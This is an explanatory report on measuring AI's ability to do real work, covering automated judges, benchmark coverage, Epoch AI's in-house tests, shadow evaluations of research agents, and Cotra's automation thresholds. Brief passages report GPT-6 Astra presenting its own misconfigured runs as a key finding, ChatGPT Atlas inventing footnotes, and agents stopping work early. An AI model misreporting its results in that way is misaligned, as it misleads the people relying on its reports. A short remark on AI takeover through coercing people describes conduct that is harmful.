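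The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the evaluators with an AI agent that opened both versions of a project in the appropriate software and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted the judge's threshold on four older models until it accepted about 3% of their work, as people had. They then used it on two newer models that had played no part in the adjustment:

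| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 15, so at least 28 or so of the judge's acceptances were wrong. The judge's score for GPT-5.5 was also higher than the score people later gave Fable 5, which completed more than twice as many projects as GPT-5.5.

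The judge failed largely because it needed the same skills as the agents it was judging, including the ability to use professional software. In one project, the client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model was untextured and misshapen. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to discover this.

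This is a serious problem for cheap measurement. A threshold that works for old models depends on the faults in their work. The faults in newer models' work are harder to see, so the judge can become less accurate just when researchers most want to know how much has changed. Correcting it requires people to grade each new model's work, which removes much of the saving.

Automated judges are more useful for ranking models. The Center for AI Safety's judge ranked them in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, not far below the 71% agreement between experts. It agreed less often when grading OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because it is based on GPT-5 and models tend to rate their own output more highly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a version of GDPval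 that uses Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. It compares models only with each other, so it can't show how close their work is to that of professionals.

### How much of the economy's work the tests cover

Benchmarks cover a limited and lopsided sample of work. For *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, Zora Z. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford used a language model to match more than 10,000 examples from 43 AI agent benchmarks to O*NET's descriptions of computer-based work. GDPval had the widest coverage, with 47.8% of work activities. All 43 benchmarks together covered 56.5%, so the other 42 added 8.7 percentage points.

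Most of the examples came from software. The researchers matched 8,622 of them to computing and mathematical occupations, which employ 5.2 million people in the United States, and only 676 to management, which employs 11 million. Computing therefore had about 27 times as many examples per worker as management.

These figures overstate coverage, because a single example can count as covering an activity that people do in many different ways. They also depend on how finely the work is divided. By OpenAI's count, the public GDPval tasks cover 63% of O*NET's 41 broad work activities but only 14% of 1,470 more specific tasks.

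Both benchmarks also leave out much of the work that involves other people. GDPval excludes tasks that require talking to colleagues, using a firm's proprietary software or drawing on unwritten knowledge. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes teamwork, tutoring and anything else that depends on contact with the client. An AI system could therefore score 100% on both and still be unable to do most of the jobs from which the tasks are drawn.

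### Whether the scores predict adoption

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that GDPval falls short as a leading indicator of automation, because models matched experts on it soon after its release while AI's economic effects remained small.

That judgement was early, coming four months after the GDPval paper, which had itself pointed out that technologies such as electricity and computers took years or decades to spread. Four months is too short to distinguish an indicator that leads economic effects by five years from one that predicts nothing. But unless GDPval's defenders say how long the delay should be, no lack of economic effects can ever count against the benchmark.

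GDPval is more informative about how people will use AI than about when. Brand and Burnham expect that high scores on such tests would lead professionals to delegate more tasks and spend more of their time planning and checking, as programmers already do. OpenAI's calculation of checking time supports this. On this view, a rising GDPval score predicts that employees will use AI more, but not that firms will manage without them.

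The Remote Labor Index is a better guide to replacement, because a client who accepts the AI's work no longer needs the freelancer. At a 15.8% automation rate, a client who tried Fable 5 first on every project would save an average of about $100 per project in freelancer fees, if its successes were spread evenly across cheap and expensive projects. On a median project worth $200, the saving would be about $32. Running the model can cost up to $150, and the client also has to check the result without a professional's version for comparison. For many of these projects, the client would still do better to hire the freelancer straight away.

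If every attempt cost the full $150, the client would break even on the average project at an automation rate of about 24%, not counting time spent checking the work. Adoption could therefore stay low for a long time and then rise quickly once the rate passes that point. It should also start earlier in some kinds of work, because a client who knows that AI does logos well can use it only for logos.

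But a low automation rate on the Remote Labor Index doesn't rule out rapid adoption in the fields it leaves out. These include customer service, where Klarna was using an AI assistant at scale in 2024, and writing, which the researchers excluded because AI was good at it.

GDPval can be tested more directly, because OpenAI reports win rates by sector and occupation. In 2025 the strongest models came close to parity in government, retail and wholesale, and did much worse in some other sectors. If GDPval predicts adoption, office workers in those three sectors should start relying on AI sooner than those in sectors where the models did badly.

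## Open-ended work judged by the people who know it

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give AI a complete brief for each task. Brand and Burnham consider such tasks too self-contained to indicate that AI could automate a whole profession. An employee often has to work out what is wanted, find the material and notice when a plan is failing. Several researchers have therefore given up tasks that are easy to grade. They let AI attempt real, loosely specified work, and someone who knows that work decides whether the result is good enough.

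### Anson Ho's three tasks

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tested AI on his own job in February 2026. He thinks people who build benchmarks have focused too much on what is easy to measure. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, he chose three tasks that the organisation's staff had done and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each one. He counted an attempt as a success only if he would use the AI's work in practice.

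The first task was to rebuild the interactive website for GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, which has more than 40 parameters. Ho gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the academic paper, the original site and descriptions of the graphs. It produced a working website, but many of its predictions were very different from the real model's, and some features were missing.

The second was to write a newsletter article about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. Ho supplied the topic and the data. Claude Opus 4.5's first draft had no graphs, left out some of the survey questions and explained the forecasters' errors with claims for which Ho found no justification. He gave it about forty comments over two rounds, because his own drafts also get comments from colleagues. The new versions fixed some problems but introduced others, and he concluded that he would rather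 start from scratch.

The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and to the newsletter platform Substack, a tedious job that takes Ho about two hours. Claude, working through a browser extension, could not copy the whole text, so it read the article from the screen one screenshot at a time. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than 10,000 subscribers.

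Ho then forecast when AI would succeed at each task on its first try:

| Task | Chance by the end of 2026 | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the GATE website | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish the article on both sites | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho finds writing an article easier than building the website, but he expected AI to take longer to master the writing. One reason is that good writing is hard to score, which makes it hard to train for. Another is that there is less money in writing than in software. He counted about 1.7 million software engineering jobs in the United States, with median pay of $133,000, compared with some 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000.

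Ho did not expect to lose his job in early 2029 even if all three forecasts came true. For example, if Claude became better than the staff at preparing questions for Epoch AI's podcast, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He added that people often can't tell what the next obstacle is until they reach it. Both points illustrate Newman's progress paradox within a single job.

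A test that took an hour of one person's time is weak evidence of what AI could do with a careful setup, and Ho said he could have done much more to help it. The test is better evidence of what a busy user would get. The forecasts may prove more valuable than the results because they have dates and a stated standard, although only Ho can judge whether an article is good enough for him to use.

### Epoch AI's tests of its own work

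Epoch AI has since turned the exercise into a series, the Epoch Automation Reports. For the first report, in October 2026, Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six models 11 tasks from the organisation's work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

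Epoch AI graded the work by hand, using lists of the criteria it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

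The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still crammed far too much into one chart, while a staff designer produced a simple one. GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment on other models. It limited their output length so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

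A score of 65% does not mean that 65% of the work is automated, because the models may have met the easier criteria, as Hong and colleagues point out. The score also doesn't measure how long a person would need to correct the rest, which could be ten minutes or most of a day.

Suppose a task has ten criteria, and a model's success on each is independent of the others. If it meets each one 65% of the time, it will meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 80% per criterion, it will meet all ten 11% of the time, and at 93%, nearly half the time. Real criteria are not independent, but the example shows how average scores could climb for a long time before Epoch AI could hand over many tasks, and how quickly the number of those tasks might then rise.

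Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch AI now partly automates basic charts and has already removed that task from the test. Removing it holds down the score, as with Newman's self-polluting milestones. Adding a twelfth task with full marks to 11 tasks that average 65% would raise the average to about 68%.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a second test, which covered those two models and four others. All six fell short of the employee standard, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra fell short despite scoring 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Epoch AI published the two reports less than six weeks apart, so the repeated result is weak evidence about the pace of improvement. A model could also improve a great deal and still not meet the standard.

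The result is consistent with Ho's low odds for 2026, since two of the five areas resemble his first two tasks. But 11 tasks are a small sample. A model that fails all of them could still have a true success rate as high as 24% on work of this kind, at 95% confidence. The test also allows only one attempt and no feedback, which is harsher than what a new employee would face, or than Ho's own test of article writing.

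### Shadow evaluation

Scientific research is a harder case, because even experts may struggle to judge an answer to a question they have not studied. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote that paper graded the agent's version as if reviewing it for a conference. They call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the researchers without seeing their findings.

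Other developers had submitted AI-written papers to ordinary blind peer review. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this is a poor test, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. The reviews are also unreliable. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

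The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first is about whether researchers can measure a language model's personality traits and adjust them separately by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second is about designing an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should sound when new data make the predictions less accurate, but stay silent when the data have changed harmlessly.

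Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days, with a $3,000 budget for model usage and additional computing power for experiments. It could search the web, delegate work to other agents and send its drafts to AI reviewers.

The authors rejected both papers, giving the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1. In the second project, the agent had tried a few warning signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

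The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Both authors said the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators, including Newman, for predictions. Of the eleven who answered a question about errors, nine wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in error loops.

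The agent struggled once its first ideas failed. In the personality project, it planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. In the other project, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly because of small or artificial tests, and never tried a fundamentally new one in the remaining days. David Africa, an author of the personality paper, noticed that whenever the agent gave up an idea, it replaced it with a more limited and duller one.

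Criticism from the agent's own AI reviewer did not help much. The reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it, in which case developers could use a model that judges research to train one that produces it. But the study had only two bad papers to go on, so it couldn't show whether the AI reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

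The agents also managed their resources badly. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the draft again. They forgot instructions as the work went on, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. However, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents disguised bad results. They began with ambitious claims and dropped them when the evidence went the other way.

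To check whether the software around the model was the problem, the researchers repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. This agent did better in finding real data to work with, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving only a few hundred dollars of that for writing. It made no original contribution either.

### How far two rejections can be trusted

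Two failures in two attempts prove little. The twelve collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and at that rate both papers would fail about half the time. The records of how the agents worked are stronger evidence, because the same mistakes recurred in different projects and with a different company's model.

The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and after months on the same question they may have preferred their own approach. This probably didn't decide the outcome, since excessive length and conclusions drawn from too few experiments are faults whichever approach a grader prefers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They published the reviews and survey answers so others could check their interpretation, but withheld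 the detailed logs for the paper that was still unpublished.

The test was also demanding because the agents had six days for a question that had taken the authors months, and they had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. More time might not have helped, since the agents left much of their budget unused.

A bigger limitation is that newer models have overtaken both of those in the study. Kirgis and colleagues could not use Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. Models have also become much better at exploring since then, at least in the ARC-AGI-3 games, so a late-2026 model might not give up on new ideas as quickly as Opus 4.8 did.

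There is also no good evidence that the problem has gone away. GPT-6 Astra ran a faulty pilot experiment for Epoch AI and mistook its own error for a discovery, which is the kind of poor judgement that the paper authors complained about. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 don't show that this judgement has improved, because mathematicians had already stated the problems precisely and could check whether a proof was correct. In the shadow evaluations, the agents also had to decide what would count as a convincing answer.

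### Open-world evaluations

The shadow evaluations come from CRUX, a group led by researchers at Princeton University that promotes what it calls open-world evaluations. These are long, messy, real-world tasks that researchers study in small numbers, often by reading the record of everything the agent did. One reason to use them, according to AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, is that a benchmark can make an agent look less capable than it is, for instance if a CAPTCHA blocks it from a task it could otherwise have done.

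In an open-world evaluation, a person can step in and remove such an obstacle. During the shadow evaluations, a recurring fault in the agent software crashed the session, so Kirgis and colleagues added a way to restart from the project files. One run needed 14 restarts and the other five. An automatic benchmark might have recorded both runs as failures. The researchers also extended the deadline by a day and asked the agents to rewrite papers that were almost impossible to follow. They documented each intervention, but every intervention makes it harder to tell what the agent could do alone.

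Some of these evaluations have had more encouraging results. In an earlier CRUX experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 built and released an iPhone app on its own. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used Claude agents to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Both projects were large, but their goals were much clearer than that of an original research paper.

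### Businesses run by AI agents

Running a business is open-ended too, and its profit or loss is a natural score. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work.

The shop lost money. Claude let customers talk it into discounts, sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and for a time told people to pay into an account that did not exist. Anthropic later reported that newer models with better tools and stricter procedures had largely stopped the losses. Andon Labs has since moved on to Andon Café in Stockholm, where people make the coffee and an AI agent manages the business.

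The shop came close to Newman's refund milestone, since Claude had to make decisions with real money while customers tried to take advantage of it. Anthropic's staff tested it in ways that no examiner would have thought of. But the customers were unusual, because many of them worked for the company that made Claude and enjoyed trying to fool it.

Profit is also an imperfect measure of an AI manager's skill. A café's profit depends on its location, rent and human staff, and curious people may visit because an AI runs it. A profit earned from that curiosity would be a degenerate solution, much like the publication of Racter's book. A fair test would need several similar cafés, some with AI managers and some with human ones, and enough time for the novelty to wear off, which would probably be too expensive to do often.

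### The price of realism

These tests stay small mainly because they are expensive. Each run of a shadow evaluation costs thousands of dollars, and the evaluation also needs days of an expert's time and authors willing to share an unpublished paper. Researchers could test many models on an ordinary benchmark for the price of a few runs.

Repeating the test is just as difficult. The personality paper is now public, so a future agent could look up the answer. Researchers can use new unpublished papers, but if a 2027 model succeeds, it will be hard to tell whether the model was better or the question was easier. Epoch AI can reuse its own tasks more easily if it keeps the answers private, but it would have to make sure its graders did not become stricter or more lenient over time.

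Subjective grading is easier to improve. Researchers could ask a second expert to grade the same work and report how often the two agree, as OpenAI did for GDPval. They could also break the overall verdict into parts. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), reviewers judged whether a project could accept an agent's code without substantial extra work, and separately recorded whether the problem was in the core function, tests, documentation or formatting. A client who rejects AI work for its formatting is much closer to accepting it than one who rejects it because it fails to function.

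### Why closed benchmarks are still useful

Even a detailed record of a failure may not reveal its cause. The collaborators on the shadow evaluations read about the same agents, but some thought the agents lacked creativity, while others thought they reasoned badly or had become stuck on their first conclusion. To choose between these explanations, researchers need to rerun the task, changing one condition at a time, which closed benchmarks make possible.

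Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI experiment in which several leading models played a complex board game 30 times and wrote notes on what they had learned, but did not improve. Because the game stayed the same, Epoch's researchers could see that the models were failing to learn from practice, which a single six-day project could not have shown. With its two harnesses, ARC Prize could similarly measure how much a model gains when it can keep its earlier reasoning.

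Researchers can also use a second test to rule out an explanation for a model's success. Epoch AI found that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the easiest setting of *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game that is nearly ten years old. Models might have done well because they had read so much about the game, so the researchers also tried the sequel, released in 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with 17% at the original's. The figures are not directly comparable because the sequel's hardest setting is easier, but prior knowledge alone can't explain the model's success.

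Burnham, who helped test AI on Epoch AI's own work, also leads its benchmarking team. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, he and his colleague Tom Adamczewski discuss why saturation is less alarming than it seems and the place of human evaluation in future benchmarks. Open-ended tests and closed benchmarks can be combined. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that their agents stopped work early, and they point out that agents did the same on PostTrainBench, a closed benchmark in which agents train small language models. Its organisers had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up. Researchers could vary the deadline on such a benchmark hundreds of times, which would be too expensive with unpublished papers, and learn whether agents misjudge the time they have or can't think of anything else to try.

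## Ajeya Cotra's thresholds: what happens if the people are removed

Even the most realistic test of AI on human work may leave out something a job depends on. In 2026 Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed milestones based on how much an industry would still produce if all its workers disappeared. These milestones avoid the problem because they don't require a list of tasks.

### Self-sufficient AI

One of Cotra's proposed thresholds is self-sufficient AI, a population of AI systems that could maintain itself and keep growing without any human labour, physical or mental. Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated when this might happen. The magazine Asterisk published their conversation as *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

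Cotra imagines a plague that kills every human. The AI systems would have to keep their power plants running and repair whatever broke. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon and etch the silicon into chips. AI systems that knew how to do all this would still not be self-sufficient without robots or other machines to do the work.

She likes the milestone because it is easy to picture and because it bears on the risk that AI drives humanity extinct. If AI systems killed everyone before they were self-sufficient, they would soon stop running too.

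### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Self-sufficiency would come after many other changes, so Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, defines three thresholds that apply to any sector of the economy. She starts from the fact that removing all the people from a major sector would always have cut its output by 100%. Machines do much of the work on a modern farm, but they would stand idle with nobody to operate them.

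- **Adequacy:** AI alone produces something, so removing the people cuts output by less than 100%.
- **Parity:** removing the AI would cut output by more than removing the people would.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would raise output.

AI reaches adequacy in a sector if it would produce anything alone, parity if it would produce more alone than people would alone, and supremacy if it would produce more alone than the sector produces now.

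Suppose a sector produces 100 now and would produce 40 without AI. The table shows four possible cases.

| Output without people | Loss from removing people | Loss from removing AI | Thresholds met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | None |
| 5 | 95 | 60 | Adequacy |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | Adequacy and parity |
| 105 | −5 (a gain) | 60 | All three |

The two losses add up to 160, 155, 100 and 55. They would have to add up to 100 only if neither people nor AI affected what the other produced. Usually each makes the other more productive, so some of the output needs both and is lost when either is removed. In the last row the total is below 100 because people reduce what the AI produces.

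In Cotra's farming example, output would fall by 100% without people and probably by well over 90% without machines, so the two losses add up to far more than 100%. The example also shows that parity can be a low bar. If farmers without machinery could produce only 8% of today's harvest, machines that produced 9% on their own would reach parity, although most people would starve. Parity depends on both how capable the AI is and how much people have come to rely on it.

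Cotra had earlier set a threshold that is stricter in this respect, defining the full automation of AI research as the point at which a leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. In the table, that would require output above 75 without people, so the third case has reached parity but not full automation.

"Without AI" also needs a definition, because some kinds of AI have been in use for decades. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, restates parity as the point at which a sector would do better to fire its people than to go back to the AI of 2020.

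Supremacy takes cost into account. In chess, a person working with a computer can still draw against a computer playing alone by always making the move their own computer suggests. But the person contributes nothing and costs money to support, so anyone who wanted the most wins for their money would use the computer alone.

### Cotra's estimates

Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, the factories that make them and the power plants that supply their electricity. This gives six milestones. She expects these two areas to set the pace for every other sector.

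In April 2026, Cotra thought that AI was already making AI companies more productive but had not reached adequacy in research. She thought that if agents replaced all the researchers, the agents would probably get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She was not certain, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years. She expected adequacy in the next couple of years and parity a couple of years after that. At parity, AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands, which she thought could bring supremacy within another year.

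Redwood Research gives Cotra's median dates as early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production. Redwood's own medians are early 2031 and late 2034, although its second milestone also includes everything needed to win wars. The gap between two medians tends to overstate the expected wait between the milestones, because each step has a small chance of taking a very long time and those chances add up.

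She expects production to follow research so closely because automated research should produce AI systems that learn new skills, including how to operate robots, from far less data. The remaining work would mainly be to build enough robots and install the AI in enough places.

Self-sufficient AI is close to adequacy in AI production but slightly harder to reach. If AI systems could replace 5% of their chips each year without human help, they would have reached adequacy. But if 20% of the chips wore out each year, the AI population would shrink, so the systems would not be self-sufficient.

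### Lee's objections

In the Asterisk debate, Cotra says that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee mainly argues that physical technology spreads slowly even when it works. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship, a company whose small robots deliver lunches along pavements. The robots seemed useful and needed no major breakthrough, so he thought they would soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that repairs, the human labour still required and low profit margins slowed their spread.

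Humanoid robots are much harder to build. Lee doubts that today's robots come close to matching human hands, which have many touch sensors and can pick things up without crushing them. A prototype might also cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years after a good prototype to build between 100 million and a billion cheap, durable robots.

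Cotra replies that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and that poor software probably limits them more than poor bodies do. If so, better AI could make existing designs useful, and production might then grow as predictably as solar panel production has.

The number of robots needed makes a large difference. Suppose factories make 10,000 this year and double production every year. They will have made a million by the seventh year and 100 million by the fourteenth. Cotra says millions of robots would be needed, which could fit her ten-year forecast, but Lee's 100 million could not. Durability matters just as much. If each robot lasted only a week, there would not be a million working at once until the fourteenth year.

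Extrapolating from present production is also doubtful. In *How fast could robot production scale up*, Epoch AI points out that doubling is much easier from a few hundred robots than from half a million, and that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Epoch AI still gives the trend some weight, because humanoids are growing faster than many products did at a similar stage.

Lee's better objection is that firms may never need robots that can do everything. A machine fixed to a factory floor is cheaper and easier to repair than a humanoid, and a person can bring it the parts. He expects firms to automate 95% to 99% of a job this way and hire someone for the rest. Such a factory might not even reach adequacy by Cotra's definition, because it would stop without that person. An economy could therefore automate nearly all its work and still produce nothing without people.

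They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more intelligent AI could work out the rest from textbooks and by trial and error.

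Lee questions how profitable it would be to replace a chip factory's workers. It would save their salaries, but he doubts it would make the factory run much faster, and he expects most routine tasks there are already automated. Cotra thinks the gain would come from building more factories, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, isn't expanding quickly enough to meet the demand she expects. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable but suspects the hard part is transferring the specialists' expertise.

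Cotra's answer works better for chip factories than for the thousands of other products the chip industry depends on. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, pointed out that there may be much less incentive to automate a supplier several steps up the supply chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do that work, so her forecast still depends on robots arriving sooner than Lee expects. She also thinks AI might bypass robots by inventing tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks they could take decades to develop.

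Cotra and Lee agree more about weaker versions of the milestone. Lee thinks AI could run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them. But he thinks this would take tens of millions of people, because somebody has to be there when, for example, a machine at a mine in Chile needs help. Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand people working alongside millions of robots would be enough.

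Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She wants someone to map the whole supply chain and track how the number of people it needs falls, which researchers could do without removing anyone. The number also matters for AI takeover, since AI that needed only a few hundred people might be able to coerce or recruit them.

### Why nobody can observe the thresholds directly

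Lee's objections have little bearing on AI research, because most of it happens on computers. But no company will remove all its researchers to test whether AI has reached the threshold. Cotra admits that it will be hard to tell when AI reaches adequacy, because nobody would hand research over to AI that could barely do it.

The same applies to parity, where a company could still lose a large part of its output by removing the people. But a company at supremacy would do better without its researchers, which gives it a reason to let them go. Supremacy might therefore be the first threshold that anyone sees a company cross, even though it is the last of the three.

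The thought experiment also doesn't specify how long the people are gone. Training runs already under way would continue for a while, so an AI company might make some progress in the first week even if its agents were incompetent. Cotra's prediction that research would stop "within weeks" suggests she has a longer period in mind. A test of adequacy would need to set that period in advance.

One smaller experiment is to leave an agent alone with a single research question, as in the shadow evaluations. But a company also has to choose its questions and divide its computing power among them, and an agent that succeeds at single projects could still fail at that.

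The loss from removing AI is easier to estimate than the loss from removing people, because companies have records from before AI did much of their research.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The nearest real measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use AI models for free.

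METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

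Faster AI progress is not necessarily caused by AI. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR is confident the current acceleration is not explained by faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much Anthropic would slow down without AI. If the old pace was 1 and the present pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. People alone would manage 1.2, so removing the AI would slow progress by 40%. On the scale of the earlier table, people alone would produce 60, and AI would reach parity only if it could produce more than 60 alone. We can't tell how much AI would produce alone from how fast people and AI work together.

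The loss could be greater than 40%, since researchers have got used to working with AI and have already made the easier discoveries. It could also be smaller. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI makes researchers faster, Anthropic has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Allowing for that extra computing power brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, which would put the loss from removing AI below 25%. The better estimate depends on whether Anthropic would have kept the extra computing power without the AI that made it worth having.

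Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws a more dramatic conclusion from METR's report, on which she did not work. She estimates how much AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and only the methods have sped up, then methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three times.
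2. Better methods require both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour. A speed-up of two to three times therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much in all.

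Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, which is close to her result. But the second step assumes that computing power for experiments grew no faster than before. If it had doubled relative to its old trend, tripling the pace at which methods improve would take 4.5 times as much labour instead of nine.

Even a tenfold speed-up would not establish adequacy. Tractors greatly increase what a farmer can produce, but they can't harvest anything without a farmer. Similarly, agents that write code and run experiments could greatly speed up research and still depend on researchers to decide what is worth trying.

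Some forecasters nevertheless expect near parity soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict when a company would rather have AIs as its only researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Before METR's report, the forecaster among them who expected the fastest progress gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. All of them now think it will probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

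Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation now looks closer but is less sure what would follow. A doubling of the pace rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would stop AI labour from speeding up research. The shortage could still hold research back later, and Cotra's step from parity to supremacy might then take much longer than a year.

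Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the company thought publishing it could help other developers move faster. According to Cotra, the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a related threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra explains that the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if it is plausible that AI is responsible rather than extra computing power or some other input. The company can compare this threshold with its own records because it doesn't have to imagine what would happen without its people.

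The threshold was still hard to apply. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated from one of the private figures that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

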